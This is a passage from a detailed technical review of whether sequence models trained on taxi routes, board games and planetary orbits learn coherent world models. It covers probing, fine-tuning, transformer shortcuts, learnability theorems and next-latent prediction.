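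In the figures Vafa and colleagues published, networks with better scores on the probe transfer worse, although they report the opposite. They combine the two scores into a ratio, respecting / (1 − distinguishing), and report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 with accuracy on the three tasks. These correlations are unsigned. When recalculated from the published tables for all ten networks, they are almost exactly the same size, but all three are negative. The untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio, about 23, because it distinguishes nearly everything and respects very little, and it also transfers badly. But the correlations are also negative for the five pretrained networks alone. A network that makes almost random distinctions can get an excellent ratio, so the ratio is a poor predictor of transfer.

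The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. As the number of labelled Othello positions grew from 10 to 500, the transformer's score for respecting state fell from 0.86 to 0.58, and its score for distinguishing state rose from 0.36 to 0.85. All of these positions came from the first ten moves of a game, because the researchers needed many different move sequences that led to the same boards.

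Vafa and colleagues also tested what the networks might be using instead of the full state. Every network was worse at distinguishing two different states when they had the same legal next moves than when they had different ones. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 on boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on the others. The researchers also fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board. Even when it put discs in the wrong places, its board often had exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

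This suggests that the networks group states by what can happen next, much as the random-walk taxi model gives corners with the same exits similar directions, which makes confusing those corners less harmful. But states that share legal moves also tend to be similar in other ways. On the five-position line, the three inner positions have the same legal moves and are on average 1.3 steps apart, while pairs whose legal moves differ average 2.3 steps. A network that confused neighbouring positions would therefore show the same gap. The drawings of wrong boards with the right moves are better evidence of grouping by legal moves.

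### From Kepler to Newton

When a transformer trained to predict orbits doesn't learn Newton's law, the cause may be how it receives the data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed three parts of the set-up in *From Kepler to Newton*, and each change had a different effect.

Liu and colleagues first examined how the transformer encodes positions. A transformer that reads binned coordinates starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so the lists for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for distant bins. It has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a coordinate from the learned lists had an R² of only 0.86. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit using these lists, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network without an accurate map of space can't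 compute distances, let alone forces that depend on the square of the distance.

Using fewer bins helps. In small networks trained on sine waves, the error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. With very large data sets, the improvement slowed down.

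The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as plain numbers, so that it doesn't need to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that a network predicting a long orbit uses each prediction as input for the next, and with plain numbers the small errors soon send the predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity. They corrected this by adding random noise to the positions in the training data, so that the network learned to continue from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers worked better than bins for every training set size they tried.

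With these two changes, the network represented orbits as ellipses, as Kepler did. When it could see the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. The third change limited the network to the last two positions. This reversed the results, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. At intermediate lengths, the network shifted gradually from representing the ellipse better to representing the force better.

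The reason is clear from the equation of motion. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

**r**(t+Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t−Δt) − Δt² · GM **r**(t)/|**r**(t)|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the star. With only two positions, the simplest way to predict the bend is to compute the acceleration. A network given 100 positions can instead fit a curve through them and extend it.

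The simplified data also helped, because the formula depends on GM, which was 1 for every orbit in these simulations. In the original data, the star's mass varied, and inferring it takes at least three positions, enough to see how sharply the path bends. So restricting the network to two positions could not have worked on the original task without other changes. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did not test their networks with the inductive bias probe, so it is unknown whether the Newtonian network would transfer better to new tasks.

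The Newtonian network predicted orbits less accurately than the Keplerian one. It estimates acceleration from two positions, so errors in those positions have a large effect, while the Keplerian network fits an ellipse to 100 positions, whose errors partly cancel out. Researchers choosing between the networks by accuracy would have picked the Keplerian one.

According to the abstract of *From Kepler to Newton*, the law is "impossible to learn" without such built-in assumptions. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) found a less drastic way to introduce physics. They kept the 7,000 bins and the usual next-token training, but also trained the network to output each planet's angular momentum. For a planet at (x, y) with velocity (vₓ, vᵧ), this is proportional to xvᵧ − yvₓ. It stays constant throughout an orbit, which is equivalent to Kepler's second law,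 that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The extra training improved long forecasts, even though the network did not use the angular momentum output when generating them. But Christou and colleagues found that a more accurate readout of a physical quantity doesn't automatically lead to better long forecasts, which is consistent with the poor forecasts of the network with the best readout of force.

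### Does fine-tuning measure what the network had learned?

Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to test. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that this destroyed knowledge of physics that the orbit transformer already had. They repeated the experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear readout of the force from the unchanged network, using simulated systems unlike those in its training data:

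| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear readout of the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

After fine-tuning, distance and speed became harder to read, mostly in the deeper layers. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. The same is true of our own solar system, which has only one star. But Vafa and colleagues report that the larger data set behind the five laws had stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses, so a lack of variety in mass can't explain those results.

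Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was beforehand. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had not learned to predict a simulated supernova. A linear readout of the explosion's energy had an average error of 140%, but fine-tuning reduced this to 18%. The fine-tuned network had evidently learned the task from the new labels.

Their orbit result also has weaknesses. The best formula symbolic regression found for their linear readout was 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term, which they write as a function of the distance and the star's mass. The inverse-square part lacks the two masses that multiply it in Newton's law. They also list a fine-tuning learning rate five times the one Vafa and colleagues settled on, and larger updates could have caused some of the damage. Above all, the network may not use a force that a probe can read from it. A probe could also read position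 from the shortest-path taxi model, but editing that position had little effect on the model's turns.

There is some evidence that performance after fine-tuning does depend on what a network learned earlier. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) reports on networks that first learned to model a Rubik's cube and then learned to solve it. Without this preparation, networks solved almost none of the 2×2 cubes. The best-prepared network solved 12.9% after training on examples and 37.7% after further training by trial and error. After both kinds of training, accuracy was higher for networks from which a probe could read the cube's state more accurately before they learned to solve cubes. More preparation could also have improved other abilities, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the world model.

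Vafa and colleagues can also reply that they were testing how a learning algorithm generalises, not measuring stored knowledge. They define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, which turns a small data set into a prediction rule. If fine-tuning erases the network's information about distance, that information is of little use to anyone who adapts the network in this way. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the result applies to the network together with a fine-tuning method, and the choice of method matters a great deal. Changing only the last layer gave a correlation of 0.65 instead of 0.05.

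### Is an ellipse a world model?

For a single undisturbed planet, the Keplerian and Newtonian networks differ less than Liu and colleagues' description suggests. They treat the Keplerian network as a curve-fitter and credit only the Newtonian one with real understanding. When the star's mass is known, four numbers fix the planet's state. These can be two coordinates and two components of velocity, or the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse and the planet's place on it. Each set can be calculated from the other. A network that tracks the second set and moves the planet along the ellipse at the right speed represents both the state and how it changes, so it has a coherent world model for this simple case.

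The choice of description nevertheless affects the inductive bias probe. Vafa and colleagues list as an advantage that their method doesn't depend on how a network represents the state. This holds for the line and for Othello, where the probe only checks whether two states are the same. In the orbit tasks, however, the answers are linear functions of masses, positions and velocities. These functions are complicated when written in terms of the ellipse, so a hundred examples might not be enough for a coherent Keplerian network to learn them. A low score would show that the network isn't Newtonian, but it wouldn't show that the network lacks a world model.

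The difference between the two kinds of model matters when something disturbs the orbit. If a passing object gives the planet a push, its old ellipse no longer predicts its path, but the law of force still applies. Two steps after the push, a network that fits a curve to the last 100 positions would still be using mostly positions from before it, while a network that sees only the last two would be using only new ones. Liu and colleagues expect a Newtonian network to perform far better in situations unlike its training data, but they describe this as speculation and did not test it.

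## Why accurate prediction does not force a consistent model

Training adjusts a sequence model to reduce one number, its average surprise at the next token:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log m(next token | tokens so far).

Here m is the probability the model gives to the token that came next, and the sum runs over all N tokens in the training data. Two networks that give the same probabilities to those N tokens have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Because the formula has no term for states or consistency, a network will learn a consistent world model only if the data and the relative ease of learning different procedures happen to favor one.

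### What the data leave out

In the town with three corners, a street joins every pair of corners, so every shortest route is a single move. A complete set of shortest routes has six rides, such as A to B by going E and A to C by going NE. Together, these rides contain the whole street map. Someone could combine them to work out that a taxi bound for C that has gone E from A by mistake should now go N. But no ride in the data has a second move, so the loss is the same whatever a network predicts after that mistake, and a table with six entries fits the data as well as a map does.

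Missing information is therefore only part of the problem. The Manhattan data for shortest paths contain 120 million tokens, an average of about 12,000 for each of the 9,846 streets. Some streets are surely rare in the data, but the model almost certainly had enough evidence about where most streets lead. However, its training data included no routes in which a taxi had gone the wrong way.

Expert data can also lack information about the rules. A legal move that no good player makes is absent from the records, just as an illegal move is. This is one reason Balogh and Jelasity also tried training chess networks on all the legal moves at once.

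### Errors that cost almost nothing

Random walks include bad turns, but some situations are very rare in them. Beckmann and colleagues found most of the illegal turns in states late in a ride but still far from its goal. These make up 0.1% of the states on familiar rides and 5.4% of those on the map-making rides.

Suppose a model chose an illegal turn in half of these states and made no mistakes elsewhere. On familiar rides, its accuracy would fall by 0.1% × 0.5, or 0.05 percentage points, and 99.95% still rounds to 100%. On the map-making rides, the same flaw would lower accuracy by 5.4% × 0.5, or 2.7 points. The effect on whole routes would be much larger, because one illegal turn makes a whole route illegal. A ride that passed through five such states would stay legal only about 3% of the time.

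The effect on the loss would be just as small. If the model put half its probability on illegal turns in these states, its loss in each would rise by log 2, or 0.69, which averages to 0.0007 per move. Even a perfect predictor has a loss of about 0.69 per move on a walk that picks at random between two legal streets, so correcting the flaw would lower the loss by roughly a thousandth of its value.

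The real model is much better than this imaginary one. Illegal turns were about 24 times as frequent in the long-and-far states as in others, since these made up 5.4% of the states but contained 57.4% of the illegal turns. But only 8.5% of the map-making rides included an illegal turn. If those rides averaged at least 32 moves, the median distance to the goal, the model made an illegal turn in fewer than 3% of the long-and-far states. Correcting these errors would reduce the training loss by only a tiny amount.

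Such states are not rare in absolute terms either, since a thousandth of 4.7 billion tokens is 4.7 million moves. But there are about 21 million combinations of position and destination, so most would never occur this late in a ride. The network has to handle those by generalising from more common situations.

Beckmann and colleagues also followed a smaller taxi model through its training on random walks:

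| Training updates | Corners with exactly the right legal moves | Corners located at least 90% of the time | Map-making rides with no illegal turn | Success on the hardest detour test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 8.8% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 71.1% | 48.5% | 29.0% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 97.6% | 87.0% | 59.5% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 95.0% | 77.0% |

The model first learned to group corners by their legal moves, which reduces the loss on every ride, and only later learned to tell the corners in a group apart. After 10,000 updates, its knowledge of legal moves had stopped improving, but half of the unfamiliar rides still failed. Further training reduced these failures, so small reductions in loss can add up to a large gain in robustness if training lasts long enough. This was a single run, and it doesn't show whether the remaining failures would also disappear.

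### Procedures that are cheaper than tracking the state

The obvious way to follow a taxi is to update its state after each move, with q(t) = T(q(t−1), a(t)), where q is the state, a is the move, and T is the update rule. Recurrent networks work this way. A transformer such as Othello-GPT has too few layers to apply these updates one after another over a long sequence, so it has to use another method.

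Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied what that could be. They call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. They proved that a reasonably small shortcut exists for every finite automaton. The idea is to combine moves before applying them to any state. Take a line of five positions, where L means "go left if possible" and R means "go right if possible". For the sequence L, R, R, R, a network can work out what each half does from every starting position, and then join the two:

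| Start | After L, R | After R, R | After L, R, R, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last column comes from looking up each entry of the second column in the third. Every round of joining halves the number of pieces, so a sequence of 100 moves takes seven rounds instead of 100 steps.

Many automata have even shorter solutions. One layer can track whether a switch is on or off by counting the flips and checking whether the total is odd. For the line, two layers are enough, however long the line or the sequence, because the network can find the last time the walker was at an end and count moves from there. For a large class of automata, which the paper calls solvable, the number of layers needed doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. The main exceptions involve complicated shuffles, such as rearranging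 five objects in every possible way. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fixed number of layers is enough for those at every length.

These shortcuts are exact, so a network that used one would have the right state after every sequence of the length it was built for. A network can therefore skip step-by-step computation without having an incoherent world model. The shortcuts that training finds can be less reliable. Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers to output the states of many different automata. The networks successfully learned shortcuts, but these generalised poorly to unfamiliar sequences, including longer ones.

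A simple case shows why this is likely. A walker starts in the middle of a line of 41 positions and moves left (L) or right (R). For sequences of up to 20 moves, the walker's position is the number of Rs minus the number of Ls, because the walker can't push against an end before the 21st move. A network trained on such sequences could therefore use this count and ignore the ends. The count has the same training loss as the exact procedure and is easier to compute. On random sequences of 100 moves, about 7% of walkers would push against an end, and the count would usually be wrong from then on.

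Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that language models trained to track shuffles learn different procedures. Some learned what the paper calls an associative algorithm, which joins groups of moves across successive layers, as in the table above. Others computed the parity of the arrangement in their early layers. Every shuffle is equivalent to an even or an odd number of swaps, so a model can find the parity by counting. Parity rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders of five objects, and the later layers use an associative procedure to find the right one among the other 60.

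Models that used the purely associative procedure tended to generalise better and learned faster. The procedure a model learned depended on its architecture and earlier training. So the task alone doesn't determine how a network tracks the state, even when the network has high training accuracy. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use either procedure to follow situations described in ordinary language.

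### What examples can teach in principle

Unlimited data would not remove every obstacle. In 1967 E. Mark Gold analysed a learner that sees only the legal sequences of a language, one by one and in any order, with each eventually appearing. The learner guesses the language after every example, and it succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes.

Suppose a town has a bridge that a taxi may cross either at most n times per ride, for some unknown n, or any number of times. Each version of the town is a finite automaton. A learner that can identify the limit in every town that has one must guess "at most one" after seeing enough rides with no more than one crossing. Now suppose the town has no limit, and an opponent chooses the order of the rides. The opponent shows rides with at most one crossing until the learner guesses "at most one", then adds rides with two crossings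 until it guesses "at most two", and so on. The learner keeps changing its guess forever and never settles on "no limit".

In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who both worked on the original taxi study, set the learner an easier task. From some point on, it must generate only new, legal sequences, but it doesn't have to identify the language. They proved that this is possible for any list of candidate languages, even an infinite one, as long as each language contains infinitely many sequences. In the town with the bridge, the learner can simply generate new rides with no more crossings than the most it has seen in one ride. Those rides are legal in every town that fits the evidence. The general proof also has to handle candidate languages that don't nest inside one another.

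Such a learner might never make an illegal move, yet its outputs would always imply a bridge that closes after k crossings. This is the clearest case of a model that generates only legal sequences but has the wrong world model. This possibility is also why Balogh and Jelasity test their chess networks only for soundness.

The two theorems explain less about the trained networks than they may seem to. A learner that knew Manhattan had at most 4,580 corners would have only finitely many maps to choose from, so Gold's obstacle would not apply. The networks' main fault is making illegal moves, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan show a learner can eventually avoid. They don't show that a transformer trained in the usual way will learn to do so, or how many examples it would need.

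### Next-latent prediction

If the usual objective doesn't favour a consistent state, one remedy is to add a term that does. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, by Jayden Teoh and colleagues, proposes such a term in a method called NextLat.

Let h(t) be the activations of the last layer after token t. An ordinary transformer can look back at any earlier token whenever it needs to, so it doesn't have to gather everything relevant into h(t). NextLat trains a small second network, f, alongside the transformer. Its job is to predict the next activations from the present ones and the next token alone:

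ĥ(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t+1)).

The training loss becomes

L = L(next token) + λ₁ · error(ĥ, h) + λ₂ · KL(h, ĥ).

The second term measures how far the predicted activations are from the actual ones. The third measures how much the token probabilities computed from the two differ. To reduce these terms, the transformer has to put into h(t) whatever h(t+1) will depend on, other than the new token. It could also reduce them by making all its activations alike, so the training procedure treats the actual h(t+1) as a fixed target rather than adjusting it to make the prediction easier. For the taxi task, f also has to predict up to eight moves ahead, using its own predictions as input. After training, the transformer works without f.

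Teoh and colleagues prove that if the token probabilities are exactly right and f predicts the next activations exactly, the activations h(t) must be a belief state, a summary that is as useful for predicting the future as the entire history. This is because h(t) determines the probabilities of the next token. For each possible token, f gives h(t+1), which determines the probabilities of the token after that, and so on to the end of the sequence.

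The theorem doesn't guarantee a compact state. If h(t) were a complete list of the tokens so far, f could predict h(t+1) by adding one token to the list, and both conditions would hold. Two routes to the same corner can therefore have different belief states, although histories with different futures must. Any pressure to merge the states for those routes has to come from the limited size of h(t) and the difficulty of learning f. The first condition is also very strong. On random walks, exact probabilities would already make the implied map correct, with or without NextLat, so the theorem adds only a claim about where the network keeps the information.

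The experiments therefore matter more than the proof. Teoh and colleagues trained four networks on the Manhattan random walks, each built on a transformer with 88 million parameters and trained for six passes through the data. Two of the comparison networks learned to predict several future tokens instead of future activations. One predicted each token separately ("multi-token"), and the other took the intervening tokens into account ("joint").

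| Training | Valid routes | Compression | Effective dimensions | Success with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85.0% |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95.0% |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87.0% |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95.0% |

"Effective dimensions" estimates how many independent directions the activations use. NextLat has the best or joint best result in every column, and its reconstructed map has fewer false streets, most of them short. But plain multi-token prediction raised detour success by just as much while leaving compression unchanged, so detour success can improve without compression improving.

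These scores aren't comparable with those of the original taxi models, because Teoh and colleagues used only pairs of corners up to 50 moves apart, half the original limit. They did so to keep failures of long-range planning out of the results. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original tests on two of the networks, the benefit was much smaller:

| Measurement | Next token only | NextLat |
|---|---|---|
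| Compression | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Success on the hardest detour test | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Map-making rides with no illegal turn | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Streets found by the probe | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Steps on which the wrong corner is strongest | 0.56% | 0.24% |
| Such slips corrected within five moves | 91.2% | 77.4% |

The standard error of the compression score in the original study was about 0.02, so chance could account for much of the first difference. The last two rows suggest why behaviour improved so little. The NextLat network loses track of its position less than half as often, but is slower to recover. Multiplying the rates gives a lasting error on roughly 0.05% of steps for both networks, though this is approximate because one slip can span several steps. NextLat does seem to have improved the network's representation of where streets lead, which is what f has to predict.

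The method helped more on a number puzzle in which the network combines four numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 33.1% to 54.8% when f predicted one step ahead, compared with 39.2% for multi-token prediction over the same distance. At eight steps ahead, the gap narrowed to 58.7% against 57.3%. For a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests rose only from 58.8% to 59.2%, and next-word prediction became slightly worse.

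In another experiment with shuffles of five objects, a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of 12 shuffles failed on sequences of 36, with or without NextLat. But the small network f, started from the transformer's activations after the first token and then run on its own, was more than 95% accurate on the longer sequences. It had learned a rule for one step that it could repeat. The transformer supplied f's training targets but could not use that rule itself, because it had too few layers to apply it 36 times.

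### What each repair supplies

Other changes to training have had mixed results. Networks trained on random walks or random games learned the rules better than those trained on expert data, at least when there was enough data. Adding noise to planetary positions stopped small errors from ruining long forecasts. Training chess networks to output the board made the board almost perfectly readable but didn't make the strongest attack less successful.

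Whether a repair supports the claim that robustness produces world models depends on how the repair works. Noise forces a network to cope with more situations without giving it any information about states, so if a better world model appears, the demand for robustness may have produced it. Board prediction, however, gives the network the state as a label, and training on the full set of legal moves gives it part of the transition rule. Liu and colleagues fixed brittle shortcuts with a scratchpad, where the network writes out intermediate states and reads them back, but this method also relies on states that the experimenter provides. A world model that results from such labels is not evidence that robustness would have been enough.

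NextLat is harder to classify. It provides no map or board, since its training targets are the network's own activations. But it builds in the assumption that each move updates a single summary of the past, and a world model has the same form. Its results are therefore better evidence of the value of this assumption than of the effects of demanding robustness.

Random data are also an imperfect test because they change two things at once. They contain wrong turns and their consequences, so the network sees a wider range of situations. They also make every legal move equally likely, so predicting the next token is nearly the same task as listing the legal moves, and the data supply much of the transition rule. Expert routes that resume after forced wrong turns would separate the two effects, because the network would have to recover from detours but would still be trained to predict only efficient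 moves. None of the taxi studies trained a model on such routes, although Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding more rides that are long and still far from their goal.

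## Whether the experiments meet the theorems' conditions

No experiment can refute a correctly proved theorem, but one could refute the claim people use these theorems to support, that any AI system with broad enough competence must contain an accurate model of its environment. A counterexample would be a system that copes with a wide range of goals or disturbances, as measured by a test that doesn't check for a world model, but from which nobody can recover an accurate one. Such a system would have to violate some technical premise of the theorems, such as full observation.

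One failed attempt to recover a world model doesn't show that every attempt would fail. The impossible street maps came from an algorithm that tried to fit thousands of a model's routes at once, and another procedure might do better on the same model. The taxi model trained on shortest paths nearly always finds the shortest route, so someone without a map could prompt it for a route between every pair of corners, keep the routes that consist of a single turn, and use the longer routes to settle conflicts. Nobody seems to have tried this. It might produce a fairly good street map, but the model's performance would still collapse after a detour.

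The systems in the experiments also differ in several ways from the agents that Richens and colleagues describe:

| System | Task | Chains of sub-goals? | Sees the full state? | Outputs change the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi models | continue a ride to one destination | no | no, only the origin, destination and past turns | yes |
| Othello and chess networks | predict the next move | no | no, only the past moves | yes, when they play |
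| Language models doing sums | give the answer | no | yes | no |
| Orbit transformer | predict the next position | no | no, the masses are missing | no |

Richens and Everitt's theorem about changed environments fits the orbit transformer better, since predicting a planet's position doesn't move the planet. But that theorem requires good performance after announced changes, such as when someone doubles the star's mass and tells the network. Researchers trained the orbit transformer on undisturbed orbits and never tested it this way.

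### Reaching a destination without a map

The taxi models come closest to the agents in the theorem because each ride has a goal. But the goal is a single destination, which counts as one sub-goal, and the main theorem gives no information about agents that handle only one sub-goal at a time. The theorem about myopic agents doesn't help either, because it covers only goals that the agent must achieve with its next step.

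A taxi that wanders at random shows why reaching single destinations is such weak evidence of a map. At every corner it picks a direction at random, and it stays put if no street leads that way. In a connected city it will eventually reach any destination with probability 1, so its failure rate on these goals is zero. Yet it has no map, and nobody could extract one from its choices, because their probabilities don't depend on its location or destination.

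The example also works without randomness. A driver could follow a fixed, endless list of turns that contains every finite sequence of turns somewhere. In a connected city with deterministic streets, some finite sequence visits every corner no matter where the driver starts. The driver will eventually reach that sequence and so pass through the destination.

Longer goals make it easier to distinguish the wanderer from a taxi with a map. Suppose the goal in the three-corner town is to eventually reach A and then go straight to B, to C and back to A. A taxi with a map always succeeds. The wanderer has a one-in-six chance of choosing the right direction at each of the three steps after reaching A, so it succeeds with probability 1/216, or about 0.5%.

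The wanderer's failure rate on this goal is above 0.99 but below 1. This is why any failure rate below 1 guarantees an exact map only for deterministic agents, and why the version Cifuentes proved for randomising agents requires a failure rate below 0.5.

The taxi experiments had a time limit, which made them harder in one respect than the theorem's goals. In 99 moves, a taxi that wandered without regard to its destination could visit at most 99 new corners out of 4,580, so it would reach a randomly chosen destination at most about 2% of the time. The random-walk model reached its destination on 81% of the map-making rides. A theorem about goals with unlimited time can't explain that success. A time limit also doesn't seem to be enough to force a network to learn a full map. The shortest-path model nearly always arrives by the quickest route on familiar kinds of trips, but probes could find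 only about a quarter of the streets in its activations.

### Knowing where the taxi is

The theorem's agent sees the current state at every step, whereas a taxi model can lose its place and make illegal turns even if it has an accurate street map. Richens and colleagues accept that their procedure may similarly underestimate the knowledge of an agent that has a good world model but makes planning mistakes. In such cases, probing might find a world model that questioning the agent does not reveal. If Beckmann and colleagues are right about the random-walk model, its poor scores largely come from mistakes in using an accurate map.

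The missing information also makes the taxi model's success more impressive. To update its position after a turn, the model has to work out the next corner from the previous corner and the turn, which is what the transition rule does. The theorem's agent is told the next corner. So even without a theorem about goals, we can conclude that a taxi model that reliably tracks its position on unfamiliar rides must have learned a good deal about where streets lead, unless it can get by with adding up rough distances.

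A researcher could give a taxi model full observation by starting a new prompt after every turn, with the taxi's current corner as the origin and the same destination. The researcher should count illegal turns rather than arrivals, because a model that always took its most probable turn might go back and forth between two corners forever. If the illegal turns nearly disappeared, this would strongly suggest that the model's knowledge of the streets was sound. In the closest existing test, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position in the activations after every move, which removed about two-thirds of the rides with illegal turns.

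None of the theorems for hidden states fits the taxi models well. Goyal and Yadav require resets, which are easy with a sequence model because the researcher can feed it the same tokens again. But they also require a standard of optimality on a rich class of goals that no taxi model meets.

The average-regret theorem in *What Capable Agents Must Know* is less demanding, but how much it requires an agent's memory to distinguish depends on how often the tests include histories that call for opposite predictions. Suppose an agent's memory merges two histories, and the bet with a 90% chance of winning after one has a 10% chance after the other. Whatever the agent bets, its average regret over the two is at least 0.44. But if such pairs make up only 0.1% of the tests, they may add only 0.00044 to the overall average.

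The states in which the random-walk model makes most of its illegal turns are equally rare on familiar rides, so the model can have an excellent average despite serious confusion in those states. The paper points out that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states that its goals never test.

### Predicting one step at a time

Training scores a sequence model on one token at a time, so the model resembles the myopic agents that Richens and colleagues consider, which optimize only the result of their next action. An optimal myopic agent need not have a world model. However, the resemblance is too limited to conclude that myopia explains the incoherent maps.

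A myopic agent's choices reveal only how its actions rank, but a sequence model assigns a probability to every possible token, and training penalises errors in the sizes of these probabilities. This training is like asking an agent to bet on the same event at many different odds, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* shows that these bets are enough to recover the probability.

The myopic agent also sees the state, whereas a predictor has to infer it from the history. Vafa and colleagues proved that perfect next-token prediction on random walks would imply a coherent world model, even though each prediction covers only one step.

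The problem with next-token training therefore seems to be more the histories it leaves out than the fact that it predicts only one step ahead. This fits a result in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, where training a network to predict several turns ahead left its compression score almost unchanged. In the shortest-path data, predicting even the next turn may require information about streets many blocks away, because that turn depends on the whole route to the destination.

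### What rules of thumb can refute

The theorem concerns only what an outsider can work out from the agent's choices, so finding heuristics inside a network doesn't contradict it. An agent could choose its actions by combining thousands of crude rules, and if it met the standard of competence, an outsider could still recover an accurate model from its policy. The Othello network trained on synthetic games shows how this is possible, since its rules are fallible but its outputs are almost entirely coherent.

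Heuristics matter for looser versions of the claim. *General agents need world models*, the researchers' lay summary of their theorem, describes the lesson as "no capability without understanding". According to the summary, agents can't do things without learning an accurate model of the task, much as a person needs a mental model of the board, the moves and the opponent to play chess.

The theorem applies to an agent that is good at a wide range of goals in one environment. Playing chess well is a single goal, so the theorem doesn't show that a model that does it must have a world model. The shortest-path taxi model is a good counterexample to the looser claim that competence at a task requires an accurate world model, since it finds excellent routes with a poor internal map. Llama3-8B also answers short addition problems with 97% accuracy using rules that often fail to apply when they should.

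### The case that the theorems are empty

So far, every apparent counterexample has failed to meet the theorems' conditions. The taxi models navigate only to single destinations, the board-game networks have no goals, and the shortest-path model fails after one wrong turn. A sceptic could fairly ask whether any system would ever count as a counterexample. If researchers can attribute every incoherent world model to a lack of robustness, the theorems may be true but apply to no real system.

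This objection is especially strong for street maps and board games. When both the agent and the world are deterministic, the agent's failure rate on any achievable goal is either 0 or 1. Even the condition that this rate stay below 1 on every such goal therefore requires the agent never to fail.

The goals used in the proof make matters worse. In the three-corner town, the agent might face this choice:

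- open with SW, then set off E from A and reach B;
- open with S, then set off E from A and end up anywhere except B.

The agent's opening move answers the yes-or-no question "Does going E from A lead to B?" With three corners, six directions and three possible results, the town has 54 such questions. Manhattan, with eight directions, has about 168 million. An agent that never fails answers all of them correctly, and those answers together make up the street map. The premise that the agent never fails therefore almost contains the conclusion, and the proof only has to collect the answers.

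Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that such uniform standards are unrealistic. They prove that a deterministic agent that has no memory and is not optimal will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. Small faults can compound. For example, if an agent's chance of success on one sub-goal is 99% of the best possible, and a longer goal repeats that sub-goal independently 300 times, its chance of success on the longer goal is about 5% of the best possible.

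Lu and colleagues also observe that an agent can do well despite a badly wrong model of parts of the world that its tasks don't involve. Completing a task on a website, for example, may depend mainly on one step, such as logging in. Under a worst-case standard, a failure anywhere counts against the agent, even one that never affects its work. Useful systems might therefore never meet the theorem's standard.

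Their proof is narrower than this conclusion because it concerns agents without memory, which choose each action from the current state and the goal alone. Suppose such an agent's goal is to go E from A, return to A, and then go NE. It will leave A in the same direction both times and fail, however accurate its map is. The agents that Richens and colleagues consider can use their whole history. Their critics' proof also allows goals of unlimited depth, but in a deterministic world, goals with three sub-goals are enough to recover every transition. The proof therefore doesn't show that the theorem's premise can't be met, and the argument from deterministic worlds is the more serious problem.

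Richens and colleagues raise a similar worry about circularity in research on networks' internals. Researchers often infer that a network has a world model when it adapts sensibly to edits of its internal state. But Richens and colleagues argue that assuming an agent adapts well to interventions is close to assuming that it has a causal model. The worry is fair, but it doesn't undermine the taxi study, because Beckmann and colleagues observed the adaptation instead of assuming it.

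### Whether partial competence implies a partial model

When transitions are uncertain, the theorem's bounds are graded, so an agent that performs somewhat worse should have a somewhat less accurate model. The bounds even allow an agent to be ignorant of rare events. For example, if a diversion has a probability of 0.01 and an agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth 51, the estimate of that probability could be off by about 0.02, twice its true value. But graded bounds don't answer the sceptic about deterministic agents on a street map, which meet the theorem's premise only if they perform perfectly.

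The average-case theorem in *What Capable Agents Must Know* seems to fill this gap. Its bound on the average error has one part that is zero when transitions are certain, one that is proportional to the agent's average regret, and one that shrinks as the number of attempts grows. An agent that is right about most transitions should therefore have a mostly accurate map, even in a deterministic world.

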